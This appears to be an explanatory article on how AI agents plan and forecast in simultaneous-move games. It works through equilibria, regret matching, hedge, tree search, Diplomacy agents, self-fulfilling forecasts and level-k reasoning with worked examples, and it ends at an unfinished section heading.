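# Planning and forecasting by AI agents when many others act at the same time

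## What changes when everyone moves at once?

Multi-agent decision-making, a field shared by artificial intelligence and game theory, deals with choices whose results depend on what other parties choose. In games like chess, players take turns, and each sees the other's last move before choosing their own. In simultaneous-move settings, each party chooses without seeing what the others choose in the same round. Examples include sealed-bid auctions, stock exchanges when many orders arrive in the same instant, junctions where several cars pull up together, and Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their moves in secret and reveal them together. Researchers have built AI agents for all of these settings, where methods that work for one agent alone, or for two agents taking turns, often do badly.

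*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. A policy can be as simple as "always wait", or it can assign a probability to each action. A language-model agent is a large language model that receives a description of a situation and chooses actions in it. Ordinary computer code around the model, called the harness, writes its prompts, carries out its choices and reports the results to it.

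### Three kinds of setting

An agent may act alone in an environment that does not reason about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of kicking a rock down a hill. The rock's weight and the hill's slope matter, and neither depends on what the kicker intends. But a person on the same slope may dodge or strike first, depending on what they expect the kicker to do.

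When players take turns, each can see the moves made so far. A player can look ahead to the possible endings, work out what the last mover would do in each case, and reason back to the present move. Game theorists call this backward induction.

That procedure has no starting point when many players choose at once. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, lists chess and checkers as turn-based and StarCraft and Diplomacy as simultaneous. It classifies simultaneous games as games of imperfect information because each player must choose without knowing the moves the others are about to make, which matter to that choice.

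The Markov game is a formal model that covers the first and last of these cases. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes these games. Every player picks an action in the current state, and together these actions, called the joint action, determine each player's reward and the next state. A game with a single player is the same as an agent acting in a fixed environment, but when there are more players, each one's reward also depends on what the others do.

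Moves are simultaneous when each party commits without knowing what the others have chosen, even if they commit at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two rival firms planning marketing campaigns. One may settle its plan months before the other, but if neither can learn the other's plan before settling its own, they are playing a simultaneous game. Even chess becomes simultaneous if the players call out their moves from separate rooms without hearing each other. The same is true of two trading programs whose orders reach an exchange milliseconds apart, if neither could see the other's order before sending its own. Many real situations combine simultaneous and sequential moves. For example, the rival firms might fix their campaigns in secret and then compete on price in full view of each other.

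### Two robots at a doorway

Two identical robots, A and B, reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides. Each can go or wait. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| A waits | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose A moves first and B watches. If A goes, B gets −10 for going and 1 for waiting, so B waits. If A waits, B gets 2 for going and 0 for waiting, so B goes. In each case B plays its best response, the action that scores highest given what the other party does. A can predict this, so it knows it will get 2 for going and 1 for waiting. A therefore goes, B waits, and they never collide.

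If both robots must choose before either can see the other move, each still has the same best response to each move, but doesn't know which move the other will make. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own policy. The doorway has two obvious equilibria, one where A goes and B waits, and one where B goes and A waits. Two identical robots running identical programs have no way to decide which of them goes. If both must follow the same policy, the only equilibrium is a mixed strategy, a policy that chooses at random with set probabilities.

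To find the equilibrium probabilities, let p be the chance that the other robot goes. Going then yields −10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 12p on average, and waiting yields p. In equilibrium these are equal, because otherwise a robot would do better to take the action with the higher average every time. Setting 2 − 12p = p gives p = 2/13, or about 15%. Both robots go and crash in about 2.4% of meetings, both wait in about 72%, and exactly one goes in the remaining 26%. Each robot averages about 0.15, whereas turn-taking gave one of them 2 and the other 1.

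The robots' abilities, the door and the payoffs are the same in both versions, and only the timing differs. The formal model in *MINDGAMES* (2026), an arena where language models play social and strategic games against each other, also separates timing from the other rules. One function lists the players who must act in each state, and a turn-based game becomes simultaneous when that list includes several players instead of one.

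Moving at the same time instead of in turn does not always change the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, each suspect does better by confessing whatever the other does, so both confess either way. Timing matters when an agent's best choice depends on what the others do. The first mover does better when two agents meet at a doorway, while the second mover does better in a pursuit. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) gives the second mover's advantage as a reason not to model simultaneous contests as turn-based, because the model would let one side respond perfectly to a choice it could not have seen in the real contest.

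Acting at the same time can work better than taking turns. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports experiments by Huang and Xiao in which language-model agents played Mafia, a party game where a group tries to identify hidden adversaries. Groups whose agents all spoke at once identified adversaries better than silent groups did in all nine line-ups tested, which ranged from 8 to 46 players. Most of that advantage disappeared when the agents spoke in turn.

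A signal that both robots can see would prevent most of the losses at the doorway. Suppose a light picks one robot at random to go and tells the other to wait. Neither gains by disobeying, and each averages 1.5, almost ten times what it would get if both randomized independently. This arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a wider class than Nash equilibrium because, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, the parties' actions can be correlated. It is not a Nash equilibrium, which requires the parties to randomize independently.

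### Planning and forecasting

Planning means choosing one's own action, and forecasting means predicting what the others will do. The order of the two is clear when a robot kicks a rock, because it can forecast how the rock will roll and then plan the kick. The order is also clear when two robots take turns. Robot A can forecast B's reply to each move A might make, and B has nothing to forecast because it has already seen A's move.

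When agents choose at the same time, each agent's best plan depends on what the others will do, which depends in turn on what they expect that agent to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this circularity with a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits at one of them on the far side. One bridge is safe, one is exposed to falling rocks, and one is full of cobras. The safe bridge looks best, so the pursuer will expect the fugitive to use it, which is a reason to risk the rocks instead. But the pursuer can follow that reasoning too and wait at the rocky bridge. Each time the fugitive changes plans to suit a forecast, the pursuer can anticipate the change and make the forecast wrong. The pursuer has the same problem in choosing where to wait.

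At the river, no pair of definite choices is consistent with both sides' reasoning, but at the doorway two pairs are. I can go because the other will wait, or wait because the other will go, and the payoffs don't determine which.

A Nash equilibrium fixes plans and forecasts together, so that every policy is a best response to the others. John Nash proved that any finite game that treats its players alike has an equilibrium in which they all use the same policy. But *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a single player has no reason to assume beforehand that the others are playing it. In the doorway example, a robot that plays the equilibrium goes with probability 2/13. Against a partner that always goes, it loses 0.69 per meeting on average, when waiting would have earned it 1. The partner still earns 0.15 on average, the same as it would have earned by playing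 the equilibrium, so it has no incentive to change.

Some designers separate forecasting from planning. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), two language models play the leaders of nuclear powers in a simulated crisis of up to 40 turns. Each model makes a forecast before it decides, because neither can see what the other is choosing that turn. They have the full history of earlier turns and can announce their intentions, but both may still escalate, each expecting the other to back down.

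### More than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy is safe. Bakhtin and colleagues state that if the game is balanced, a player following such a policy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee does not extend to games with three players.

Coalitions require at least three players, a point that *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (2026) credits to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. A Nash equilibrium ensures only that no player can gain by changing policy alone. For example, the poker game Guts has an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy. According to *Game-theoretic analysis of Guts Poker* (2021), when there are three or more players, all but one can gain by changing their policies together, while the player left out loses.

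Opportunities for alliances are common, at least in very small games. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) sampled 1,000 random three-player games with two actions per player. In 54% of them, one player could follow a fixed policy that left the other two in a social dilemma, where both would gain by cooperating but each has a reason not to. These results show that the problem can arise under simple rules, but they are a poor guide to how often it arises in a market or on a road.

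Crowding causes problems even when agents aren't colluding. Suppose ten robots meet at the doorway instead of two, each still goes with probability 2/13, and a collision occurs whenever two or more go. The collision rate rises from 2.4% of meetings to 47%. Forecasting also becomes a larger task, because the number of possible joint actions grows from 4 for two robots with two actions each to 1,024 for ten.

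The third difficulty is that an agent may have no safe policy to fall back on. Ge and colleagues use a vote among three players, each of whom picks 0 or 1. If all agree, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the two in the majority get 1/2 each and the odd one out loses 1. "Everyone picks 0" and "everyone picks 1" are both equilibria, but a player who follows one while the other two follow the other loses every round. Ge and colleagues also prove a stronger result: in some games that treat all players alike, opponents who use different fixed policies can, without colluding, leave a player with less than an equal share even if that player makes the best possible response. A player can get an equal share if it builds a model of its opponents and they all use the same policy, changing it slowly at most. Ge and colleagues argue that large gaming platforms come close to those conditions. A handful of firms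 bidding against each other may not meet them.

### Training and testing

Self-play trains an agent by having it play against copies of itself. Two copies at the doorway might learn that the robot leaving the room goes first, and they will then pass each other smoothly. Copies trained elsewhere might learn that the robot entering goes first, which works just as well between them. But when a robot from one group meets a robot from the other, they will always either both go or both wait. Bakhtin and colleagues take language as the clearest case of such a convention, since an agent that learned a cooperative game with free-form messages purely by self-play would almost certainly not speak English. An imitation policy starts from human conventions instead, because it is trained to predict what humans did in recorded play.

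Several training methods work by reducing regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned by always playing one given action instead of what it played. Suppose a robot waits at ten doorways while its partner waits nine times and goes once, and the robot earns 1 in total. If it had always gone, it would have earned 18 from the nine clear passages and lost 10 in the one crash, for a total of 8, so its regret for not going is 7. This calculation holds the partner's choices fixed, but the partner might have chosen differently if it had noticed that the robot always went.

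Tests of an agent also differ in whether the others respond to it. An open-loop test compares the agent's output with a record that the output cannot change. If the record shows a robot stopping at the door, an agent that outputs "wait" scores and one that outputs "go" does not, but neither answer can cause a crash. In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions change what happens next. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions in the driving simulator nuPlan. In the non-reactive version, the other vehicles repeat their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. In the reactive version, they follow a simple rule that keeps them at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. In a non-reactive test of the doorway, the second robot would follow its recorded path through the door even if the tested robot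 were in the way.

*DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, describes the drawbacks of both replayed and program-controlled traffic. Replayed traffic is realistic and repeatable but never responds to the car being tested, while program-controlled traffic responds, but sometimes in ways that real drivers would not.

Even a reactive test's results depend on which partners the test supplies. If they give way, a robot that always goes will score 2 in every meeting. After release, its score depends on the adoption share, the fraction of parties running the same agent, because two such robots that meet at a door each get −10.

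## Why does planning built for turns or for a single agent fail?

Most game-playing programs plan by looking ahead through possible moves and replies. Programs that learn alone use trial and error and keep the actions that have worked best. With small changes, both kinds will run in a simultaneous-move setting and output a move, but the move alone doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it was sound.

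### Imposing an order on the moves

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails and reveal their coins at the same time. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ.

Suppose a turn-based program plays the matcher. If it treats the opponent as moving second, it scores every move −1, because the opponent can always show the opposite side. If it treats the opponent as moving first, it scores the game +1, because it can copy whatever the opponent shows. The true value is 0, because either player can guarantee an average of 0 by choosing heads or tails with equal probability.

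Bošanský, Lisý and colleagues (2016), in *Algorithms for Computing Strategies in Two-Player Simultaneous Move Games*, proved that this pattern holds for every two-player zero-sum game with simultaneous moves. Letting a player go second throughout gives a value at least as high as the true one, and making that player go first gives a value at least as low. In matching pennies these bounds are too far apart to help, but in other games they meet. Take this table of the row player's winnings, which the column player pays:

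| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 3 | 4 |

If the row player goes first, it picks row 2 and gets 3. If it goes second, the column player picks column 1 and the row player still gets 3. The simultaneous game is therefore worth 3, and neither player needs to randomize. Bošanský and colleagues used fast turn-based search to find such bounds and did the slower calculation only where the bounds disagreed. In some cases this took less than 2% of the time the standard exact method needed.

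The exact method is a modified backward induction. At each final decision, the program lists the payoff for every pair of actions, finds an equilibrium of that table, and carries its value back to the previous decision. This works for two-player zero-sum games small enough for the program to visit every position.

Larger games require sampling. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind many chess and Go programs, plays out many simulated games from the current position. In each one it moves down a tree of positions it has already seen, adds a new position at the edge, estimates that position's worth, and passes the result back up the path. A common rule for choosing actions on the way down, called UCB, picks the action with the highest score:

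average result of a + C √(ln n / n(a))

Here n is the number of visits to the position, n(a) is the number of times the search chose action a there, and C sets the size of the bonus for rarely tried actions. UCT is tree search that uses this rule.

Some designers adapted UCT to simultaneous moves by building the tree as if the players alternated, which repeats the error in matching pennies. Others let each player apply the rule separately to its own actions. Shafiei, Sturtevant and Schaeffer, in *Comparing UCT versus CFR in Simultaneous Games*, showed that the separate version can fail, using a biased rock-paper-scissors in which the two players share 100 points. Rock beats scissors 100 to 0, paper beats rock 75 to 25, scissors beats paper 55 to 45, and a tie gives each player 50. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses rock 6.25% of the time, paper 62.5% and scissors 31.25%.

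With C set to 100 for both players, UCT settled into a cycle in which each player used every action a third of the time and averaged 50, the equilibrium value. Because their choices were synchronized, no action looked better than the others in either player's statistics, so neither changed its strategy. But an opponent who always plays rock averages 58.3 against an even mix of the three actions. When Shafiei and colleagues lowered C to 50 for one player, the other ended up choosing scissors 81% of the time. Always playing rock would earn 87.5 against that policy.

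Bošanský and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that breaking ties at random brought UCT much closer to equilibrium, though it still did not converge. They point out that UCT often plays well in practice. CadiaPlayer, a program that used it, ranked first in an annual contest for general game-playing programs between 2007 and 2009 and again in 2012. Those wins are weak evidence that UCT is sound, because an opponent must find the flaw before exploiting it.

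### Predictable plans

In a turn-based game where both players see everything, a planner can safely settle on one best move in each position. But in matching pennies, where both players choose at the same time, any fixed plan loses every round to an opponent who knows it. The opponent might learn the plan from records of earlier games or by running a copy of the same program.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) gives an example from Diplomacy. France wants to move a unit from Paris into Burgundy, and Germany may order its unit in Munich to the same province. Equal forces block each other, so neither gets in. France can break the tie by ordering its unit in Marseille to support the move, but Italy can cancel that support by attacking Marseille. If France uses the support every time, Italy knows when to attack, so France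 can vary its orders to make Italy waste some of its attacks.

Ranking actions by value gives a planner no basis for randomizing among them. In a mixed equilibrium, every action in the mix has the same expected payoff, and the probabilities matter only because they prevent the opponent from exploiting the player. Tree search usually ends by playing the action it visited most often, and Bošanský and colleagues note that a program that does this cannot reach an equilibrium that requires mixing.

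However, a safe strategy can win less than is possible against a predictable opponent. If the opponent always shows heads, a matcher who randomizes evenly still averages 0, while one who always shows heads wins every round.

### Too many joint actions

A Diplomacy player gives orders to all its units at once. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 26 valid orders per unit. A player with three units therefore has about 26³ = 17,576 possible actions, few enough for a computer to list. But seven such players have 17,576⁷, or about 5 × 10²⁹, joint actions, which is far too many to list. Anthony and colleagues estimate from human games that a real turn has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal joint actions, while a chess player has fewer than 100 legal moves.

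The seven separate lists add up to only about 123,000 actions, and Gray and colleagues use sampling to take advantage of this. They draw one action for each player. Then, for each player in turn, they calculate how every alternative would have done against the six actions drawn for the others. One pass takes about 123,000 evaluations, and the random variation in the draws averages out over many passes.

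That is still too slow when each evaluation requires playing the game forward with a neural network. Gray and colleagues therefore keep only the actions that an imitation policy rates most likely, usually five for each of a player's units. A player with three units is left with 15 actions, so a pass over seven such players takes 105 evaluations. However, the search misses any strong move that the imitation policy rates as unlikely.

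### Learning while others learn

Trial and error works for a single agent because the same action in the same state keeps producing the same mix of results, so the agent's averages become more accurate over time. This stops being true when another party is learning too. As Kovařík and Lisý (2018) explain in *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games*, the game looks to one player like an ordinary single-agent task, except that the chance of reaching each next state depends on the other player's policy, which is unknown and keeps changing. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and it means the agent's older averages are based on a policy the opponent no longer follows.

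Suppose the two robots at the doorway each choose the best response to the other's last move. If both waited last time, both now go and crash. Each then expects the other to go, so both wait, and the cycle repeats. They average −5 per meeting, and every forecast is wrong because both robots switch moves at the same time.

*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) describes the same kind of cycle in a two-player coordination game, where it can trap players who always switch when another action looks better. The paper's solution gives each player some chance of repeating its last action. Eventually one player switches while the other stays put, which breaks the cycle.

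Another approach is to hold the other players' policies fixed during training. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* explains that this makes learning easier but the result fragile. The other players often have a reason to abandon those policies, and in a zero-sum game the trained agent loses whatever they gain by doing so. Designers can retrain the agent against each new policy in turn, but Anthony and colleagues warn that this may cycle, as when paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors.

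Fictitious play reduces the problem by having each player respond to the whole history of the others' play instead of just their latest policy. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average policies then converge to a Nash equilibrium.

### Equilibria that don't fit together

Two-player zero-sum games can have several equilibria, but the players don't have to agree on one. Anthony and colleagues call the equilibria interchangeable, meaning that if each player takes its strategy from a different equilibrium, the two strategies still form an equilibrium with the same value. An agent can therefore compute its strategy in advance without knowing which equilibrium its opponent has found.

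In some games, players can each follow an equilibrium strategy and still do badly because their strategies belong to different equilibria. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) gives the example of Monica and Gary, who want to spend the evening together. Monica prefers a movie and Gary prefers a football game. If both go to the movie, she gets 2 and he gets 1. If both go to the game, she gets 1 and he gets 2. If they go to different places, both get 0. Going to the movie together and going to the game together are both equilibria, but if Monica follows the first and Gary follows the second, each gets 0.

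There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each goes to their own favorite two times out of three. They miss each other on five evenings out of nine and average a payoff of only 2/3 each, less than either would get by always giving in to the other.

An agent with more computing power still does not know which equilibrium the others will follow. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) also notes that computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, even for games with a single round. Self-play does not solve the problem of anticipating other players either. Bakhtin and colleagues report that DORA, a Diplomacy agent trained without human data, did well among its own copies but badly among six human-like players.

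### Regret matching

Regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced, deals with several of these problems together. For each action, the agent keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than its policy did. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to their size. In the version that Gray and colleagues use, the policy π in round t is

πₜ(a) = max(0, Rₜ(a)) / Σ_b max(0, Rₜ(b))

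where Rₜ(a) is the total regret for action a and the sum runs over all the agent's actions b. If no total is positive, the agent gives every action the same probability. After the round, it updates each total:

Rₜ₊₁(a) = Rₜ(a) + v(a) − Σ_b πₜ(b) v(b)

Here v(a) is the payoff action a would have given against the actions the others chose in that round. The last term is the average payoff of the agent's policy against those same actions.

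In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The agent's regrets start at zero, so it first plays each action with probability 1/3. Suppose the opponent plays rock in the first round and scissors in the second.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in round 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Payoff against rock | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Regret after round 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
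| Policy in round 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Payoff against scissors | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Regret after round 2 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Policy in round 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

In round 1 the policy earned 0 on average, so each action's regret equals its payoff. Only paper has a positive regret, so the agent plays only paper in round 2. Paper earns −1 against scissors, so rock's regret rises by 2 and scissors' by 1.

Neller and Lanctot point out that an opponent who knows the method can predict the switch to paper and play scissors, just as in the table. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that average regret still tends to zero whatever the other players do, which limits the damage. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* gives the bound on average regret as Δ√k / √T, where Δ is the range of payoffs, k is the number of actions and T is the number of rounds. For rock-paper-scissors, the bound is about 0.035 per round after 10,000 rounds.

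Planning programs usually run regret matching for every player inside a simulation before they commit to a real move, so opponents never see the intermediate policies. Those policies fluctuate from round to round, as the table shows, and the guarantees apply to their average over all rounds. Gray and colleagues instead play the policy from the final round because the average may still include poor actions from early rounds.

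### Hedge

Hedge is a smoother relative of regret matching. It gives every action some probability and favors those that would have earned more in the past:

πₜ(a) ∝ exp(Q(a) / κ)

Q(a) is the average payoff action a would have earned in the rounds so far, and κ, the temperature, controls how strongly the policy favors the leading action. After an opponent plays rock once, Q is 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −1 for scissors. With κ = 1, hedge plays paper 67% of the time, rock 24% and scissors 9%, whereas regret matching would play only paper. As κ approaches zero, hedge becomes fictitious play. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a standard schedule in which κ after t rounds is proportional to 1/√t, so the policy spreads its choices more evenly at first and concentrates on the leading action as evidence accumulates.

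### What these methods converge to

Regret matching and hedge are both no-regret methods, meaning that average regret tends to zero. In general, they lead to a coarse correlated equilibrium, the type of arrangement that the light at the doorway produced. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, defines it by imagining a mediator who draws a joint action at random from a known distribution and privately tells each player its part. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player could do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed action and ignoring the mediator, while the others obey. In symbols, for every player i and every fixed action a′,

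E[uᵢ(a)] ≥ E[uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ)]

where uᵢ is player i's payoff, a is the joint action the mediator draws, and a₋ᵢ is the other players' part of it.

A correlated equilibrium is "coarse" when players decide whether to obey before they hear their recommendation. In an ordinary correlated equilibrium, they have no reason to disobey even after they hear it. The survey illustrates the difference with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which ties carry a large penalty. A mediator picks one player at random to play scissors and tells the other to play paper. Obeying earns 0 on average, and no fixed action earns more, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player told to play paper knows that the other was told to play scissors, and would rather play rock.

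No-regret learners reach such a distribution without a mediator, because the record of all the rounds they have played can serve as the mediator's distribution. A player's gain from committing to a fixed action then equals the player's average regret for that action, so if every player's average regret is close to zero, the record is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (2021) proves that some methods get there quickly. For a version of hedge that gives extra weight to the latest round, the error remaining after T rounds shrinks almost in proportion to 1/T.

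The result is stronger in two-player zero-sum games, where the average policies of two players with no regret form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose player 1's average payoff over the record is w. Since player 1 has no regret, no fixed action would have earned player 1 more than w against player 2's average policy. Since player 2 has no regret, no fixed action by player 2 would have held player 1's average policy below w. So each average policy is a best response to the other. *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2023) also shows that if neither player could gain more than ε by committing to a fixed action, neither can gain more than 2ε against the other's average policy.

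Outside that class of games, averaging can lose the coordination that players have learned. With the light at the doorway, each robot goes half the time and averages 1.5. If a designer extracts each robot's average policy and runs the two independently, both still go half the time, but they crash in a quarter of meetings and average −1.75. The 1.5 average depended on the link between their choices, which neither robot's policy contains on its own.

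A coarse correlated equilibrium can also include bad play. An action is strictly dominated if another action gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Building Champion Multiplayer Computer Poker Agents* (2013) gives a small game with a coarse correlated equilibrium that recommends such an action 25% of the time. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that in some games, no-regret algorithms can converge quickly while every player uses a strictly dominated strategy in every round. Low regret alone therefore does not guarantee sensible play. The proof chooses the algorithms adversarially, so it does not show that regret matching or hedge would behave this way.

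### Regret matching inside tree search

Because UCB fails when moves are simultaneous, researchers replaced it with no-regret rules. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games* (Lisý, Kovařík and colleagues, 2013) proved that tree search with these rules converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, provided it keeps trying every pair of actions. The proof also requires each position to pass back the average of its results so far instead of the latest result.

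Kovařík and Lisý later showed that a no-regret rule is not enough unless the search also passes back averages. They constructed a game with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which the search without averaging settles on policies that let some player gain more than 0.2 by changing policy. This happens because choices at different positions become synchronized, so the search tends to sample a good action when the result that follows is poor, and therefore underrates the action. Passing back averages removes this bias. In their experiments, however, regret matching did not have this problem, and ordinary search came as close to equilibrium as the averaged version and got there faster.

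*Simultaneous AlphaZero* adds neural networks to this kind of search. One network estimates the value of positions that the search doesn't explore further, and others supply starting regrets and policies learned from earlier searches, so regret matching doesn't have to start from zero. Becker and Sunberg developed it and tested it on a pursuit problem and on tracking a satellite, where the learned guidance generally improved the search. Their proofs cover a variant that draws its training positions from a fixed distribution, while the version they tested generates them by self-play.

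All these convergence results are for two-player zero-sum games. In seven-player Diplomacy, DORA and SearchBot, which Gray and colleagues built, apply regret matching or Hedge only to the current turn and rely on learned estimates for the rest of the game. Even for that turn, these algorithms are guaranteed to converge only to a coarse correlated equilibrium.

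## Why is it hard to forecast others who are forecasting too?

Unlike a weather forecast, a traffic forecast can change what it predicts. If drivers hear that a road will be busy, many take another route, and the road may end up nearly empty. That forecast is self-defeating. Other forecasts are self-fulfilling. If traders expect a share price to fall and sell first, their selling pushes the price down, even if nothing is wrong with the company.

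### Forecasts that change the outcome

One formula covers both cases. Let f be the number of cars in a public forecast and y the number that turn up:

y = 600 + b(f − 600)

Here b measures how people respond to the forecast, and it is negative when they avoid a predicted crowd. If b is −0.5 and the first forecast is 760, 520 cars turn up. If the forecaster then uses each day's count as the next day's forecast, the following counts are 640, 580 and 610, and they approach 600, the only forecast that comes true. If b is −1.5, the same method and first forecast lead to counts of 360, 960 and 60, and the errors keep growing.

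When b is positive, people follow the forecast instead of avoiding it. At b = 1 every forecast comes true, so a perfect record is no evidence that the forecaster knew anything about the road.

Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, after a 2020 paper of that title by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues. They call a prediction model stable if it is still the best fit to the data that appear after people respond to it. Repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the response is weak enough, as it does on the road when b is between −1 and 1. A stable model may not have the lowest possible error, because a different model might lead to data that are easier to predict.

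Agents that each forecast in private, like the fugitive and the pursuer at the river, have to predict one another's predictions. A single public forecaster has an easier task, because it can watch how people respond and look for a forecast that will still be accurate after they react to it.

### Levels of reasoning

The economist John Maynard Keynes illustrated this problem in 1936 with a newspaper contest, as Nagel (1995) recounts in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*. Readers try to pick the face closest to the average preference of all the entrants. To win, they have to predict what the others will pick rather than follow their own taste, and the others are trying to do the same.

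Nagel ran a version with numbers, often called the beauty contest game after Keynes's example. In groups of 15 to 18, each person chose a number from 0 to 100 without talking to the others. The winner was whoever came closest to a fixed multiple of the group's average. When that multiple was two-thirds, as it was in some sessions, a level-0 player, who has no view about the others, might pick 50. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and picks about 33. A level-2 player expects 33 and picks about 22, and in general a level-n player picks 50 × (2/3)ⁿ. As n increases, the pick approaches 0, the only Nash equilibrium.

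The average first choice in the two-thirds sessions was about 37, which made the target about 24.5. Nobody chose 0, which would have lost. Almost half the players chose numbers close to level 1 or level 2, and no more than a tenth reasoned to level 3 or beyond. Level 2 was about the best choice because it meant reasoning slightly further than the typical player.

Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. The median choice in the four two-thirds groups fell from around 30 to 10 or less. Nagel found no sign that players learned to reason more deeply, since the most common choice stayed about two steps below the previous round's average. Their choices fell because they were reasoning from a lower average each round.

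*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when two language-model agents reason at different depths. The harness fixed each agent's depth by having the model first predict its partner's move as if the partner reasoned one level below it. In the simplest task, the two agents chose A or B at the same time in each of 15 rounds. Each earned 5 points when their choices differed and nothing when they matched. Every game began with a match, and each agent saw its partner's last move.

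| Level | What the agent expects after a match | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The partner's last move still stands | Switches |
| 1 | The partner is level 0 and will switch | Stays |
| 2 | The partner is level 1 and will stay | Switches |

Two level-0 agents both switch and two level-1 agents both stay, so each pair matches again. In 30 games per pairing, agents one level apart scored the maximum of 75 every time, and all other pairs scored 0. Level 0 also failed with level 2, because both switch. On small grids where two agents had to get past each other, pairs one level apart needed 6 to 8 moves on average, and the rest needed 23 to 30 (the limit was 30).

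The effect was much weaker with three options. Pairs one level apart averaged between 46.5 and 74 points, and the other pairs between 40.5 and 66. Mu and colleagues also made the model's output more random in that test, so the extra option may not account for the whole change. All the agents ran on one model, LLaMA-3.3-70B.

An agent can try to work out its partner's level from the partner's past moves. Mu and colleagues built an agent that tracks how well each level would have predicted those moves. One version always assumed the level with the best record. It scored at least 70 with every fixed-level partner but 0 with a copy of itself, because both copies kept revising their guesses in the same way at the same time. Another version, which used the hedge algorithm to choose among the levels at random, scored 68 with its copy.

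### When joining pays only if others join

Some forecasts come true if everyone shares them and acts on them. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of six scholars deciding whether to attend a conference. Scholar 1 values the trip itself at 1, scholar 2 at 2, and so on. Each gains another 0.5 for every other scholar who attends, and the trip costs 4.4. Suppose everyone expects scholars 3 to 6 to attend. Scholar 3 gets 3 + 1.5 − 4.4 = 0.1 and goes, while scholar 2 would get 2 + 2 − 4.4 = −0.4 and stays home. The forecast comes true, and economists call this a fulfilled expectation equilibrium.

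When the scholars care more about each other's company, more than one forecast can come true. Suppose each other attendee is worth 1.2 and the trip costs 6.5. If the scholars expect nobody else to come, they all stay home, because even scholar 6 would lose 0.5 by going alone. If they expect full attendance, all six go, because even scholar 1 gains 0.5.

Liu and colleagues gave 50 GPT-5 agents a larger version, in which each agent forecast how many would join a network at six different prices. In equilibrium, 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 agents would join at the six prices. Without any history, the agents' forecasts had a root-mean-square error of 6.7 when each participant added 0.25 to the others' payoffs, and 14.0 when each added 0.75. They forecast too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones. Answering 25 every time would have given an error of 17.1, only slightly worse than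 the agents' error under the stronger network effect.

Part of the increase comes from the game itself. In equilibrium, raising the price by 1 reduces the number of participants by about 1.3 under the weaker effect and by 4 under the stronger one, so a small misjudgment of the price matters about three times as much when the effect is stronger.

A record of earlier rounds helped when prices moved steadily in one direction. Under the stronger effect, the error for falling prices dropped from 17.2 with the shortest history to 5.0 with the longest. When prices zigzagged toward the middle, it dropped only from 18.7 to 13.9. These errors measure distance from the equilibrium, though, not from the number of agents that joined. In Nagel's game, a forecast of 0 would have had no error by this measure but would still have lost.

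### The El Farol bar problem

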